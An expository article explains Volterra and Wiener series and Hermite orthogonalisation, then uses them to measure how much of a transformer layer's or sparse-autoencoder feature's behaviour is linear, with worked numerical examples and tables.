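# Volterra and Wiener Series and the Nonlinear Residue of Dictionary Learning

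## What are Volterra and Wiener series, and what could they tell us about a neural network?

A Volterra series expresses a system's output as a constant, plus a part proportional to the inputs, plus a part that contains products of two inputs, then products of three, and so on for as long as accuracy requires. A Wiener series regroups these terms so that the parts of different order are uncorrelated for a stated random input. Engineers and physiologists use both series for system identification, the task of recovering the rule of a system, such as a guitar pedal or a nerve cell, from records of its inputs and outputs.

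A neural network is an unusual candidate for Volterra and Wiener series because anyone who has its weights can already compute every output exactly. We still lack a description short enough to understand. Much research into the insides of networks looks for one by treating a network's internal state as a sum of meaningful directions, but this linear description leaves a remainder. The series give us a way to split that remainder into quadratic, cubic and higher-order parts and measure the size of each.

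### From the Taylor series to the Volterra series

In a linear system, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each alone, and doubling an input doubles its response. (Below, "linear" also allows a constant offset.) Araujo-Simon (2023), in *Compositional nonlinear audio signal processing with Volterra series*, points out that "nonlinear" is only a negative label, and writes the departure from linearity as an extra term. The response to two signals together equals the sum of the separate responses plus this term, which depends on both signals. A Volterra series expresses this term as a weighted sum of products of input values.

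The starting point is the Taylor series of school calculus, which approximates a smooth function near zero by f(0) + f′(0)x + ½f″(0)x² and further powers. With several inputs, products of different inputs appear next to the powers:

y = h₀ + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The order of a term is the number of input factors in it, so hᵢxᵢ has order 1 and hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ has order 2. The coefficients of all terms of one order form a kernel, which is a list for order 1, a square table for order 2 and a cube for order 3. In signal processing, the inputs x₁, x₂, … are values of one signal at successive past moments, which lets the series describe systems with memory.

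Take two inputs and the rule

y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5x₁² + 4x₁x₂.

Since x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ are the same product, only the sum h₁₂ + h₂₁ matters, and the usual convention splits it evenly, so h₁₂ = h₂₁ = 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, the constant gives 1, the linear part gives 2 + 6 = 8, and the quadratic part gives 0.5 + 8 = 8.5, for a total of 17.5. With x₂ = 0, setting x₁ to 1 raises the output by 2.5, from 1 to 3.5. With x₁ = 0, setting x₂ to 2 raises it by 6, from 1 to 7. Setting both raises it by 16.5, which is 8 more than 2.5 + 6. This difference is the interaction, and it comes entirely from the term 4x₁x₂. The term 0.5x₁² is also nonlinear, but it contributes nothing to the interaction because it involves only one input.

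Someone who did not know the rule could recover it from six measurements if it has no terms above order 2. The outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 1) are 1, 3.5, −0.5, 4, −2 and 10.5. The output at (0, 0) is h₀. Half the difference between the outputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (3.5 + 0.5)/2 = 2, the coefficient of x₁. Their average minus h₀ is 0.5, the coefficient of x₁². The same steps for the second input give 3 for x₂ and 0 for x₂². Subtracting h₀ and these coefficients from the output at (1, 1) gives 10.5 − 1 − 2 − 3 − 0.5 = 4, the coefficient of x₁x₂.

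A Volterra series with two inputs and orders up to 2 has six coefficients in general. Das, Movahedifar and Dickhaus (2023) give the formula for this count in *On the closed-loop Volterra method for analyzing and forecasting time series*. For ten inputs and orders up to ten, the count is 184,756.

The number of coefficients is one difficulty. Another is that the estimate of one term's coefficient can include the effect of a different term. Suppose the true rule also contained x₁³. The output at (1, 0) would rise by 1 and the output at (−1, 0) would fall by 1. The same six measurements would then give 3 for the coefficient of x₁ instead of 2, and we could not detect the error from those measurements alone.

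### What Volterra and Wiener contributed

The Italian mathematician Vito Volterra studied quantities that depend on the whole course of a function, as a spring's present state may depend on everything that happened to it before. The output of a linear system with memory is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the Volterra series adds weighted sums of products of past inputs. Das and colleagues trace the series to his work of 1887. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, used it in a 1942 wartime report on noise in a radar receiver, and later applied it to random inputs in the MIT lectures that became *Nonlinear Problems in Random Theory* (1958). There the input is Brownian motion, the mathematical model of a particle's random jitter, and Wiener constructs the terms of each order to be uncorrelated with everything of lower order. Fitting a cubic term therefore doesn't change the linear term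 already found.

Das and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Boyd and Chua that, under suitable assumptions, finite Volterra series can approximate any system that follows the same rule at all times and whose memory of the past fades. Theorems of this type do not give the number of terms needed. Worden, Rogers and Preston (2025), in *Machine-learning perspectives on Volterra system identification*, note that engineers have used the series for decades but have often found its terms hard to estimate, and they credit machine learning with recent progress.

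### The parts of a network that one might expand

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. At each layer, the network holds a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation. Every block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which transforms each token's activation separately. The MLP layer multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix.

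An MLP layer is therefore a system without memory. Its inputs are the coordinates of one activation, instead of the past values of a signal that an engineer would use, and each output coordinate has its own set of kernels. *Model discovery to link neural activity to behavioral tasks* explains that when a network takes the recent history of a stimulus as input, its Taylor expansion is a Volterra series with finite memory. The first derivatives correspond to the first-order kernel, and the second derivatives correspond, up to a factor of one half, to the second-order kernel.

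A Volterra series needs the function's derivatives to exist. Many networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it has a corner at zero and no derivative there. A Wiener series can still describe such a function because it relies on averages over the input rather than derivatives at a point. But according to the overview chapter *Nonlinear Systems Analysis in Vision* (1992), a Wiener series for a nonlinearity with a sharp corner cannot be converted into a Volterra series.

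### Concepts as directions

The expectation that networks are linear inside goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language models assigned to words. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one fixed direction stood for gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In the simplest formal version, which appears in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), an activation is a plain sum of concept vectors. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the form that dictionary learning uses, h = b + Σ xᵢWᵢ, where h is the activation, b is an offset, Wᵢ is a feature's direction and xᵢ is its strength.

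Yao and colleagues treat this as only one of several related claims. Others are that some linear formula can read a property off the activation, and that two related words differ by a constant vector. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others.

Whether the linear representation hypothesis appears to hold depends on which features one tests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear readout of its activations could tell white pieces from black only 62–75% of the time. When researchers used a linear readout to identify which pieces belonged to the player about to move, accuracy reached 99%. The network had encoded the pieces linearly, but relative to the player about to move rather than as black or white.

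The survey also distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Several findings count against the strong version, including the finding that days of the week lie on a circle in transformer activations. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The circle is also not a clear counterexample to linearity, because it lies in a plane, and Yao and colleagues treat a feature that occupies a plane as compatible with linearity if we no longer require each feature to have a single direction.

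### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and how to score them

Dictionary learning takes the additive formula as its model and looks for the directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write it in two steps:

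z = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder on the first line turns the activation x into a long list z of feature strengths, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The TopK design keeps only the k largest strengths, while the JumpReLU design removes every strength below a learned threshold. The decoder on the second line multiplies each nonzero strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. A feature is one dictionary entry, with its direction and its strength on a given input. L0 is the average number of features active per token, and x − x̂ is the SAE's error.

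The decoder is linear in the strengths, but the threshold makes the strengths nonlinear in the activation, so the standard tool for finding linear features is a nonlinear function of the activation.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It therefore approximates part of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the network.

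Both can be scored by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared error of a prediction divided by the variance of the quantity being predicted, or by R², which is 1 − FVU. If a quantity has variance 10 and the predictions have a mean squared error of 2, then FVU is 0.2 and R² is 0.8.

### Four questions inside "how much is nonlinear?"

Lee and colleagues complain that claims about linear representation often float free of any particular setting. In their view such a claim becomes testable only when it names the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and says whether it concerns the information an activation holds or the use that later computation makes of it. Claims about nonlinearity need the same discipline. At least four different questions go under that name:

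- Is an activation a sum of features?
- Is an SAE's error a linear function of the activation?
- Is a layer's output a linear function of its input?
- Do the effects of features on behaviour add?

Whether an activation is a sum of features is a question about the network's state, regardless of how the network later uses it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) doubt that a plain sum is enough. In *PolySAE*, they add products of feature strengths to the decoder, making the decoder a third-order Volterra expansion.

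The question about SAE error is as much about the SAE as about the network. Engels and colleagues found that a fitted matrix could predict about half of the error vector from the activation. That half may come from directions that the dictionary lacks, and the rest may come partly from the encoder's threshold.

To test whether a layer computes a linear function of its input, one can fit a linear surrogate, a single matrix and offset, and measure the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained (FVU). The same test can span many layers. Lee and colleagues describe work in which a fitted matrix and offset mapped a network's internal state for a subject to its state for the related object. This worked for pairs that often occur together in training text, such as country and capital, but failed for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

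Steering is a technique for controlling a model's behaviour by adding a feature's direction to its activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) ties the reliability of steering to when the linear representation hypothesis holds. A linear readout cannot establish how features affect behaviour, because the network may not use all the information present in its activations. Testing this requires changing two features separately and then together, and comparing the results as in the numerical example above.

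A toy network shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose two independent features, a and b, are each on (1) half the time and off (0) otherwise, and the activation is (a, b). The activation is then exactly a sum of two features.

A TopK SAE with both directions in its dictionary and k = 1 reconstructs the activation perfectly unless both features are on. In that case it keeps a and drops b, so the error is (0, ab). The product ab is not a linear function of the activation, and its best linear prediction, −¼ + a/2 + b/2, is off by ¼ in every case. The mean squared error is therefore 1/16 against a variance of 3/16, so FVU is 1/3 and R² is 2/3.

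Next, pass the activation through a layer that applies ReLU to each coordinate. Neither coordinate is ever negative, so the output equals the input, and a linear surrogate fits this data perfectly even though ReLU is nonlinear. Finally, let the network's behaviour be a score max(0, a + b − 1). The score is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, so the features' effects do not add. The four answers are yes, no, yes and no. If the score were a + b instead, only the last answer would change, to yes.

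The product ab also shows why a linear share should be reported with the input distribution. Its Volterra series has a second-order term and no linear term, yet the best linear prediction accounts for two thirds of the product's variance when each feature is on half the time, and about 18% when each is on a tenth of the time.

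## How does a Wiener series separate the linear part from the rest?

The first-order term of a Volterra series is a poor measure of how linear a system is, because Volterra terms of different order are correlated. A straight line can fit part of a cubic term, and a Wiener series moves that part into the linear term.

### One cube, two linear parts

The Volterra series of the system y = x³ has a single term, of order 3, so its linear coefficient is zero. But if the input x is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, a straight line predicts x³ fairly well, because x³ always has the same sign as x.

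To find the best line, write E[…] for the average over the input. For a standard Gaussian, E[x²] = 1, E[x⁴] = 3 and E[x⁶] = 15, and all odd powers average to zero. The slope with the smallest mean squared error is E[x · x³]/E[x²] = 3. We can therefore write

x³ = 3x + (x³ − 3x).

The cubic term, x³ − 3x, is uncorrelated with x, since E[x(x³ − 3x)] = 3 − 3 = 0. Its variance is 15 − 18 + 9 = 6, and the variance of the Wiener linear term, 3x, is 9. These add up to 15, the variance of x³, so the linear term accounts for 9/15, or 60%, of the variance and the cubic term accounts for the other 40%.

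The opposite can also happen. The Volterra series of y = x³ − 3x has a linear coefficient of −3, yet the best line through this function is flat. Its two Volterra terms have variances of 9 and 15, but they largely cancel, so the variance of the output is only 6. The variances of Volterra terms therefore need not add up to the variance of the output.

Even orders overlap as well. Since x² averages 1, a quadratic term shifts the mean of the output. Franz and Schölkopf use this case in *Implicit Wiener Series for Higher-Order Image Analysis* to explain why one must subtract the quadratic term's contribution before reading off the constant.

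The linear Volterra coefficient of x³ is its slope at x = 0, while the linear Wiener coefficient for a Gaussian input is the slope averaged over all inputs. The slope is 3x², so the Volterra coefficient is 0 and the Wiener coefficient is 3. The Wiener result follows from an identity that *Single neuron computation* (Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall) applies to nerve cells.

### Building terms that do not overlap

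The general recipe is Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. List the monomials 1, x, x², x³ and so on, and subtract from each one its best prediction from the terms before it:

Pₖ = xᵏ − Σ (E[xᵏPⱼ]/E[Pⱼ²]) Pⱼ, summed over j < k.

For a standard Gaussian input, the steps run as follows:

- Order 0: P₀ = 1.
- Order 1: x already averages zero, so P₁ = x.
- Order 2: x² averages 1 and is uncorrelated with x, so P₂ = x² − 1.
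- Order 3: the best prediction of x³ from the earlier terms is 3x, so P₃ = x³ − 3x.
- Order 4: the best prediction of x⁴ is 3 + 6(x² − 1), so P₄ = x⁴ − 6x² + 3.

These are the Hermite polynomials. Their mean squares are 1, 1, 2, 6 and 24, and in general k! for order k. Because they are uncorrelated, we can find each coefficient of the series

y = c₀ + c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + c₃P₃ + …

without knowing the others: cₖ = E[yPₖ]/k!. The variance of y is then a plain sum, c₁² · 1! + c₂² · 2! + c₃² · 3! + …, with one share for each order. For x³ the formula gives c₁ = 3, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = (15 − 9)/6 = 1, and so the shares of 9 and 6 found above.

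With several independent Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials in the separate inputs, and the order of a product is the sum of the degrees. Take the two-input rule from the previous section, y = 1 + 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5x₁² + 4x₁x₂. Its Wiener form is

y = 1.5 + (2x₁ + 3x₂) + (0.5(x₁² − 1) + 4x₁x₂).

The constant has risen from 1 to 1.5, which is the mean of the output. The linear part has variance 4 + 9 = 13 and the quadratic part has variance 0.5 + 16 = 16.5, so the linear part accounts for 44% of the total variance. The linear coefficients remain 2 and 3 because, with Gaussian inputs of mean zero, quadratic terms affect only the constant. Adding x₁³ to the rule would raise the Wiener coefficient of x₁ from 2 to 5.

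Interactions can also end up in the linear part. The function x₁x₂² is zero whenever either input is zero, so neither input has any effect alone. It can be written as x₁x₂² = x₁ + x₁(x₂² − 1), where the linear term x₁ accounts for one third of the variance. A large linear share therefore does not prove that the inputs act separately.

### The connection with regression

The constant and first-order terms of a Wiener series together are the ordinary linear regression of the output on the inputs. More generally, a Wiener series cut off at order n is the polynomial of degree n with the smallest mean squared error. *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* (Franz and Schölkopf, 2006) uses this fact to compute Wiener series by regression.

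Their proof uses the fact that the error of a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with every function in the fit, since otherwise a small change to that function's coefficient would reduce the error. The errors of the best polynomials of degree n − 1 and degree n are therefore both uncorrelated with all monomials of degree up to n − 1. The difference between the two polynomials, which is the Wiener term of order n, must then be uncorrelated with those monomials too.

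We can therefore obtain the shares in practice by fitting a constant, a linear function, a quadratic and a cubic in turn, and recording how much R² rises at each step. For x³ with a standard Gaussian input, the four fits have R² values of 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.

A linear surrogate of a network layer is thus the layer's first-order Wiener series for the distribution of activations used in the fit. The nonlinear residue is what remains of the layer's output after the best linear prediction from its input, and it equals the sum of the Wiener terms of order 2 and above. The surrogate's FVU is the share of the output variance due to those terms. Whether the residue is mostly quadratic or of much higher order cannot be determined from this FVU, but can be determined by fitting a quadratic next.

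In their image paper, Franz and Schölkopf applied the stepwise procedure to small artificial pictures, predicting the brightness of each pixel from its 24 neighbours in a 5 × 5 square. On a picture of only straight lines in various directions, the mean squared error was 583.7 for the linear model, 0.006 for the quadratic and 0 for the cubic. This matches the geometry, since it takes two bright neighbours to fix the direction of a line. On a second picture, which also had crossings or corners, the errors were 1317, 37.4 and 0.001, so the quadratic model left more error for the cubic term to remove.

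These errors were measured on the same pictures used for fitting. The quadratic in 24 inputs has 325 coefficients and was fitted to 8,056 patches, so overfitting cannot explain the fall from 583.7 to 0.006. The cubic has 2,925 coefficients, so its near-perfect scores are weaker evidence.

The shares by order do not change under an invertible linear transformation of the inputs, such as a rotation or rescaling. A polynomial of degree n stays a polynomial of degree n under such a transformation, so the best fit at each degree is the same function as before. The linear share of a network layer therefore does not depend on the basis used to describe the activation, although the individual kernel entries do.

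Regression on real data often includes a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. Franz and Schölkopf point out that terms from a penalised fit are no longer exactly uncorrelated. To fix this, they make the penalised fit first, then treat its smoothed predictions as new data and split those by order without a penalty.

### Lee and Schetzen's cross-correlation method

Most laboratories in the 1960s could not run regressions with thousands of polynomial terms. Lee and Schetzen (1965), in *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation*, introduced a simpler method that needs only averages of products. Palm and Pöpel (1985), in *Volterra representation and Wiener-like identification of nonlinear systems*, credit this method with making Wiener's theory accessible to many more experimenters, because it was fairly easy to program on their computers.

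The experimenter feeds in white Gaussian noise, whose values at different moments are independent, with mean 0 and variance A. Let x₁, x₂, … be the input values at different delays, G₀ the mean output and G₁ the fitted first-order term. The first two kernels are then

k₁(i) = E[(y − G₀) xᵢ] / A

k₂(i, j) = E[(y − G₀ − G₁) xᵢxⱼ] / (2A²).

The pattern continues: for order n, subtract all lower Wiener terms from the output, multiply by n input values, average, and divide by n!Aⁿ.

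We can apply the method to the two-input rule with A = 1. For the pair (1, 2), the average of y · x₁x₂ is 4, and half of this is 2, which is the correct kernel entry because the coefficient 4 splits evenly between (1, 2) and (2, 1). For the pair (1, 1), the average of y · x₁² is 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2.5, and half of this is 1.25, but the correct entry is 0.5. The excess arises because y has a mean of 1.5 and x₁² does not average to zero. If we first subtract G₀ = 1.5 from y, the average becomes 1, and half of this is the correct 0.5.

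Subtraction therefore matters only where an input value occurs more than once in the product. In the MIT report *Statistical Communication Theory*, Schetzen gives the formula without subtraction and makes an exception for exactly these cases. The report also extends the method to Gaussian inputs whose values are correlated. The extended method first whitens the input with a linear filter, then finds the kernels for the filtered input, and finally includes the filter in the description of the system.

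Estimates get noisier as the order rises, because products of many Gaussian values are usually small but occasionally very large. In the example y = x³, with a standard Gaussian input and no measurement noise, we estimate the linear coefficient by averaging x⁴, which has mean 3 and variance 96. About 1,070 samples bring the standard error down to 10% of the coefficient. We estimate the cubic coefficient by averaging (x³ − 3x)x³/6, which has mean 1 and variance 156.5, so the same relative precision takes about 15,650 samples.

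These figures reflect the method rather than the system, since ordinary fitting can determine a cubic from four noise-free points. Franz and Schölkopf write that cross-correlation typically needs several tens of thousands of input–output pairs. They compared it with regression at predicting the brightness of a pixel on a computer monitor from the input values of that pixel and the pixels before it on the same line. With up to 1,000 training examples, the test error of first- and second-order cross-correlation remained orders of magnitude above that of regression, and third-order cross-correlation did even worse.

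Noise also biases the shares upwards, because a share is a sum of squared coefficients, and the square of a noisy estimate is on average larger than the square of the true value. Suppose the output is pure noise, unrelated to 100 Gaussian inputs. With N samples, each of the 5,050 second-order coefficients would appear to explain about 1/N of the variance. With 50,500 samples, the quadratic terms would therefore appear to explain about 10% of an output they do not influence. The bias is worse at higher orders, which have many more coefficients. Measuring R² on fresh data avoids this bias.

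### How the split changes with the input

If the input to y = x³ has variance σ² instead of 1, the best slope is E[x⁴]/E[x²] = 3σ⁴/σ² = 3σ². The same system therefore has a Wiener linear coefficient of 0.03 for σ = 0.1 and 27 for σ = 3. Hong and colleagues give the general relation, in which the first-order Wiener kernel equals the first-order Volterra kernel plus σ²/2 times a sum over the third-order Volterra kernel, plus contributions from higher odd orders. They divide the third-order term of the series by 3!, so the kernel of x³ is 6 in their notation, and σ²/2 · 6 is again 3σ².

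For a pure cube, the linear share stays at 60% whatever the input variance, because the linear and cubic parts grow at the same rate. In a function of mixed order, both the linear coefficient and the linear share change with the variance. For y = x + x³, the Wiener linear coefficient is 1 + 3σ², and the linear share is 99.9% for σ = 0.1, 73% for σ = 1 and 62% for σ = 3. A system can therefore look almost perfectly linear when tested with small inputs and much less linear with large ones.

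Changing the mean of x also changes the shares. If x has mean 1 and variance 1, then x³ is (1 + z)³ = 1 + 3z + 3z² + z³, where z is a standard Gaussian. The shares are then 60% linear, 30% quadratic and 10% cubic, even though x³ has no squared term.

The shape of the distribution matters even when mean and variance are fixed. For any symmetric input with variance 1, the best slope for x³ is E[x⁴], and the linear share is E[x⁴]² divided by E[x⁶]:

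| Input with mean 0 and variance 1 | Best slope for x³ | Linear share of x³ |
|---|---|---|
| Three equally likely values, −1.22, 0 and 1.22 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Uniform | 1.8 | 84% |
| Gaussian | 3 | 60% |
| Laplace (sharp peak, heavy tails) | 6 | 40% |

The case with three values looks odd because a cube cannot be distinguished from a line at three evenly spaced points around zero. *Best Linear Approximation of Wiener Systems Using Multilevel Signals* (2017) uses the same fact to replace u³ with u throughout a proof, since the input u takes only the values −1, 0 and 1.

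On/off features are a still simpler case. If a is always 0 or 1, then a² = a, and no experiment with such inputs can reveal a nonlinear effect of one feature alone. Products of different features are all that remains beyond the linear part. For the product ab from the previous section, with each feature on independently with probability p, we can write a = p + a′ and b = p + b′, where a′ and b′ have mean zero. Then

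ab = p² + p(a′ + b′) + a′b′.

The linear share is 2p/(1 + p), which gives the earlier figures for p = 0.5 and p = 0.1 and about 2% for p = 0.01. So the same logical AND is mostly linear when the features are common and almost entirely nonlinear when they are rare.

So a linear share describes a system and an input distribution together. In *Improved Volterra Kernel Methods with Applications to the Visual System*, Miller, Vildavski and Norcia (2008) say that the best approximation depends on experimental choices, including the distribution of input values. They spread their inputs over the range in which the system normally operates, rather than clustering them around one value. The coefficients of a truncated Volterra series also depend on the input distribution when one fits them by least squares, and they are derivatives at a point only if one computes them by differentiating there.

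### Other distributions, other polynomials

Gram–Schmidt works for any input distribution whose moments exist and which takes enough different values. One only has to compute the averages under the distribution that actually occurs. Zabolotnii (2026), in *A Closed-Form Skew Penalty for Volterra Cross-Correlation Identification under Non-Gaussian Input*, lists the classical families that result:

| Input distribution | Polynomials in place of Hermite |
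|---|---|
| Gamma, including exponential | Laguerre |
| Beta, including uniform | Jacobi |
| Poisson | Charlier |
| Binomial | Krawtchouk |
| Negative binomial | Meixner |

For a distribution without a named family, one can estimate the moments from data and run the same steps numerically.

If a zero-mean input is skewed rather than symmetric, its square contains a linear part. For an input x with mean 0, variance 1 and third moment δ = E[x³], the second-order orthogonal polynomial is x² − δx − 1, which removes the linear part δx from x². For an exponential input shifted to mean zero, δ is 2, so the linear part is 2x. Its variance is 4, which is half the variance of x².

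The classical method, which uses Hermite polynomials and cross-correlation formulas, can lose accuracy when the input is not Gaussian. Zabolotnii derives this loss for series up to order 2. The loss is zero for every system only when the input is symmetric. With the shifted exponential input, the classical method has 32 times the risk, a measure of expected squared error, of a method matched to the input.

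*Exact Computation of Non-Gaussian Mismatch Penalties in Wiener-Hermite Cross-Correlation Identification* (Zabolotnii, 2026) shows that a symmetric input distribution no longer prevents errors at order 3. Take y = x³ and a uniform input with mean 0 and variance 1. Correlating y with x³ − 3x and dividing by the mean square of x³ − 3x gives a cubic coefficient of −0.75, although the true coefficient is 1. The reconstruction has a mean squared error equal to 70% of the variance of y, and more data does not reduce it. The error can be much smaller in practice. On a benchmark recorded from an electronic circuit, Zabolotnii's penalty was about 0.0001 for the input signal, which the benchmark's designers had made nearly Gaussian, and 0.05 for the circuit's skewed output.

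The error arises because the cross-correlation formula treats each polynomial as if it were uncorrelated with the rest. Regression solves for all coefficients at once and does not need this assumption. When the data are non-Gaussian, it gives terms that are uncorrelated for those data, which Franz and Schölkopf describe as an extension of Wiener's original series. But regression on raw powers is numerically weak because high powers of the same variable resemble each other. Zabolotnii finds that the condition number, which bounds how much small errors in the data can grow in the solution, exceeds a million by degree 5 and a billion by degree 6.

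Experimenters cannot always use a Gaussian input. In *The Viscoelastic Properties of Passive Eye Muscle in Primates. II*, the experimenters could measure only positive forces, so stretching and relaxing the muscle were not symmetric, and Gaussian noise was unsuitable. A network's activations pose a similar problem. One can feed Gaussian noise into a layer, but the resulting split into linear and nonlinear parts describes the layer's response to noise rather than to text. The strengths of SAE features are also far from Gaussian, because they are zero on most tokens.

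Dependence between inputs is harder to handle than the shape of their distribution. Products of one-variable polynomials are uncorrelated only if the inputs are independent, which Zabolotnii's results assume. A linear transformation can remove the correlations between inputs. This makes Gaussian inputs independent, but generally not inputs with other distributions. With dependent inputs, stepwise regression still gives a valid share for each order, but the terms within an order remain correlated, so its share no longer divides neatly among individual features or pairs of features.

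### Palm and Poggio's warnings

The examples so far used polynomials, for which both series exist and have finitely many terms. When infinitely many terms are needed, some systems have only a Wiener series and others have only a Volterra series. Franz and Schölkopf cite Palm and Poggio (1977) for this result. Their paper, *The Volterra Representation and the Wiener Expansion*, examines when each series is valid.

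A function can have a Wiener series without having a Taylor series that converges everywhere, and a Taylor series that converges everywhere does not guarantee a Wiener series. The function 1/(1 + x²) is bounded, so it has a Wiener series for a standard Gaussian input. Its Taylor series 1 − x² + x⁴ − … converges only for x between −1 and 1, and the input falls outside that range about 32% of the time. The Taylor series of exp(x²) converges everywhere, but under a standard Gaussian input the function has infinite variance, so it has no Wiener series and no finite variance to divide into shares. It does have a Wiener series if the variance of the input is below ¼, because the variance of the output is then finite.

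You can always convert a truncated Wiener series into a truncated Volterra series by multiplying out the polynomials and collecting equal powers, but the resulting coefficients depend on where the series is cut off. For x³, a Wiener series cut off at order 1 gives a Volterra coefficient of 3 for x. Including the cubic term changes that coefficient to 3 − 3 = 0. For ReLU, which has a corner at zero, the coefficient of x² grows without limit as more orders are added.

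A Wiener series equals the system in the sense that the mean squared error over the whole random input is zero, but the two may still differ on a particular input. Palm and Poggio gave conditions under which the equality also holds for particular inputs. Wiener's input, Brownian motion, has a nonzero probability of coming close to any continuous input signal, so it can in principle characterise a system completely. But many signals are so improbable that they hardly affect the average, and Franz and Schölkopf warn that the system's response to them may differ drastically from the model's prediction. For example, the best line for x³ predicts 12 at x = 4, where the true value is 64. A standard Gaussian input goes beyond 4 in either direction only about six times in 100,000, so errors of this size barely lower the R² of 60%.

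## How much of a sparse feature detector is linear?

The strength of an SAE feature depends only on the activation's projection onto one direction and on a threshold. But if that projection is Gaussian and the feature is as rare as SAE features usually are, a linear function of that projection explains only about 2% of the variance in the feature's strength.

### The Wiener series of a thresholded unit

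Let z be the projection, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and let the unit's output be

y = max(0, z − θ).

The unit fires, meaning its output is above zero, when z exceeds the threshold θ. This happens with probability Φ(−θ), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function and φ is the corresponding density.

As before, the coefficients come from averaging the product of y and each Hermite polynomial Pₙ. Dividing this average by √(n!) instead of n! gives the normalised coefficient aₙ = E[yPₙ]/√(n!), whose square is the variance of y contributed by order n.

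The derivative of Pₙ₋₁(z)φ(z) is −Pₙ(z)φ(z), so integration by parts gives

E[yPₙ] = E[y′Pₙ₋₁],

where y′ is the slope of the output. The slope is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. For n = 1 the right-hand side is therefore the probability of firing. For higher n it is the integral of Pₙ₋₁φ from θ upwards, which equals Pₙ₋₂(θ)φ(θ). Hence

a₁ = Φ(−θ), and aₙ = Pₙ₋₂(θ)φ(θ)/√(n!) for n ≥ 2.

Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021) derive the same coefficients for whole layers of such units in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends the formula to Gaussian inputs of any mean and variance. The shares then depend only on how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the mean.

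The total variance is E[y²] − E[y]², with E[y] = φ(θ) − θΦ(−θ) and E[y²] = (1 + θ²)Φ(−θ) − θφ(θ). At θ = 1, for example, Φ(−1) = 0.1587 and φ(1) = 0.2420. The linear variance is 0.1587² = 0.0252, the quadratic variance is 0.2420²/2 = 0.0293, and the total is 0.0753 − 0.0833² = 0.0684. The linear term therefore accounts for 37% of the total variance and the quadratic term for 43%.

| Threshold θ | Fires on | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Order 4 | Order 5 and above |
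|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 73.3% | 23.3% | 0% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 36.8% | 42.8% | 14.3% | 0% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9.1% | 25.6% | 34.1% | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| 2.66 | 0.39% | 2.2% | 9.7% | 22.9% | 29.8% | 35.4% |

The last row matches the SAEs that Koromilas and colleagues trained, which had 16,384 features with 64 active on each token. An average feature therefore fired on one token in 256, and a Gaussian projection exceeds 2.66 about that often.

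At θ = 0 the unit is an ordinary ReLU, and max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first term is linear and the second is symmetric around zero, so no odd order above 1 appears. As the threshold rises, the variance moves to higher orders. The largest share of the variance is linear at θ = 0, quadratic at θ = 1, cubic at θ = 2 and of order 4 at θ = 2.66.

Even at θ = 0, the corner gives the series a long tail. According to *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (2020), the coefficients of even order n shrink only in proportion to n^(−5/4). Halving the root-mean-square error of a polynomial approximation therefore requires about 2.5 times the degree.

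The exact form of the threshold matters little. When a feature passes the threshold θ, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs keep its full strength z rather than z − θ. With θ fixed at 2.66, the linear share is 3.5% and the quadratic share is 12.7%.

### Why rare firing means high order

The best linear fit for the unit with θ = 2.66 is 0.0012 + 0.0039z. At z = 4 it predicts 0.017, but the true output is 1.34. A steeper line would do better there, but it would increase the error on the 99.6% of inputs where the output is zero. A quadratic has a similar problem because it also rises at large negative z, where the output is zero. Even a degree-4 polynomial explains only 65% of the variance.

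More generally, Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024) prove in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* that the fraction of the unit's mean square that comes from any fixed set of low orders goes to zero as the threshold rises.

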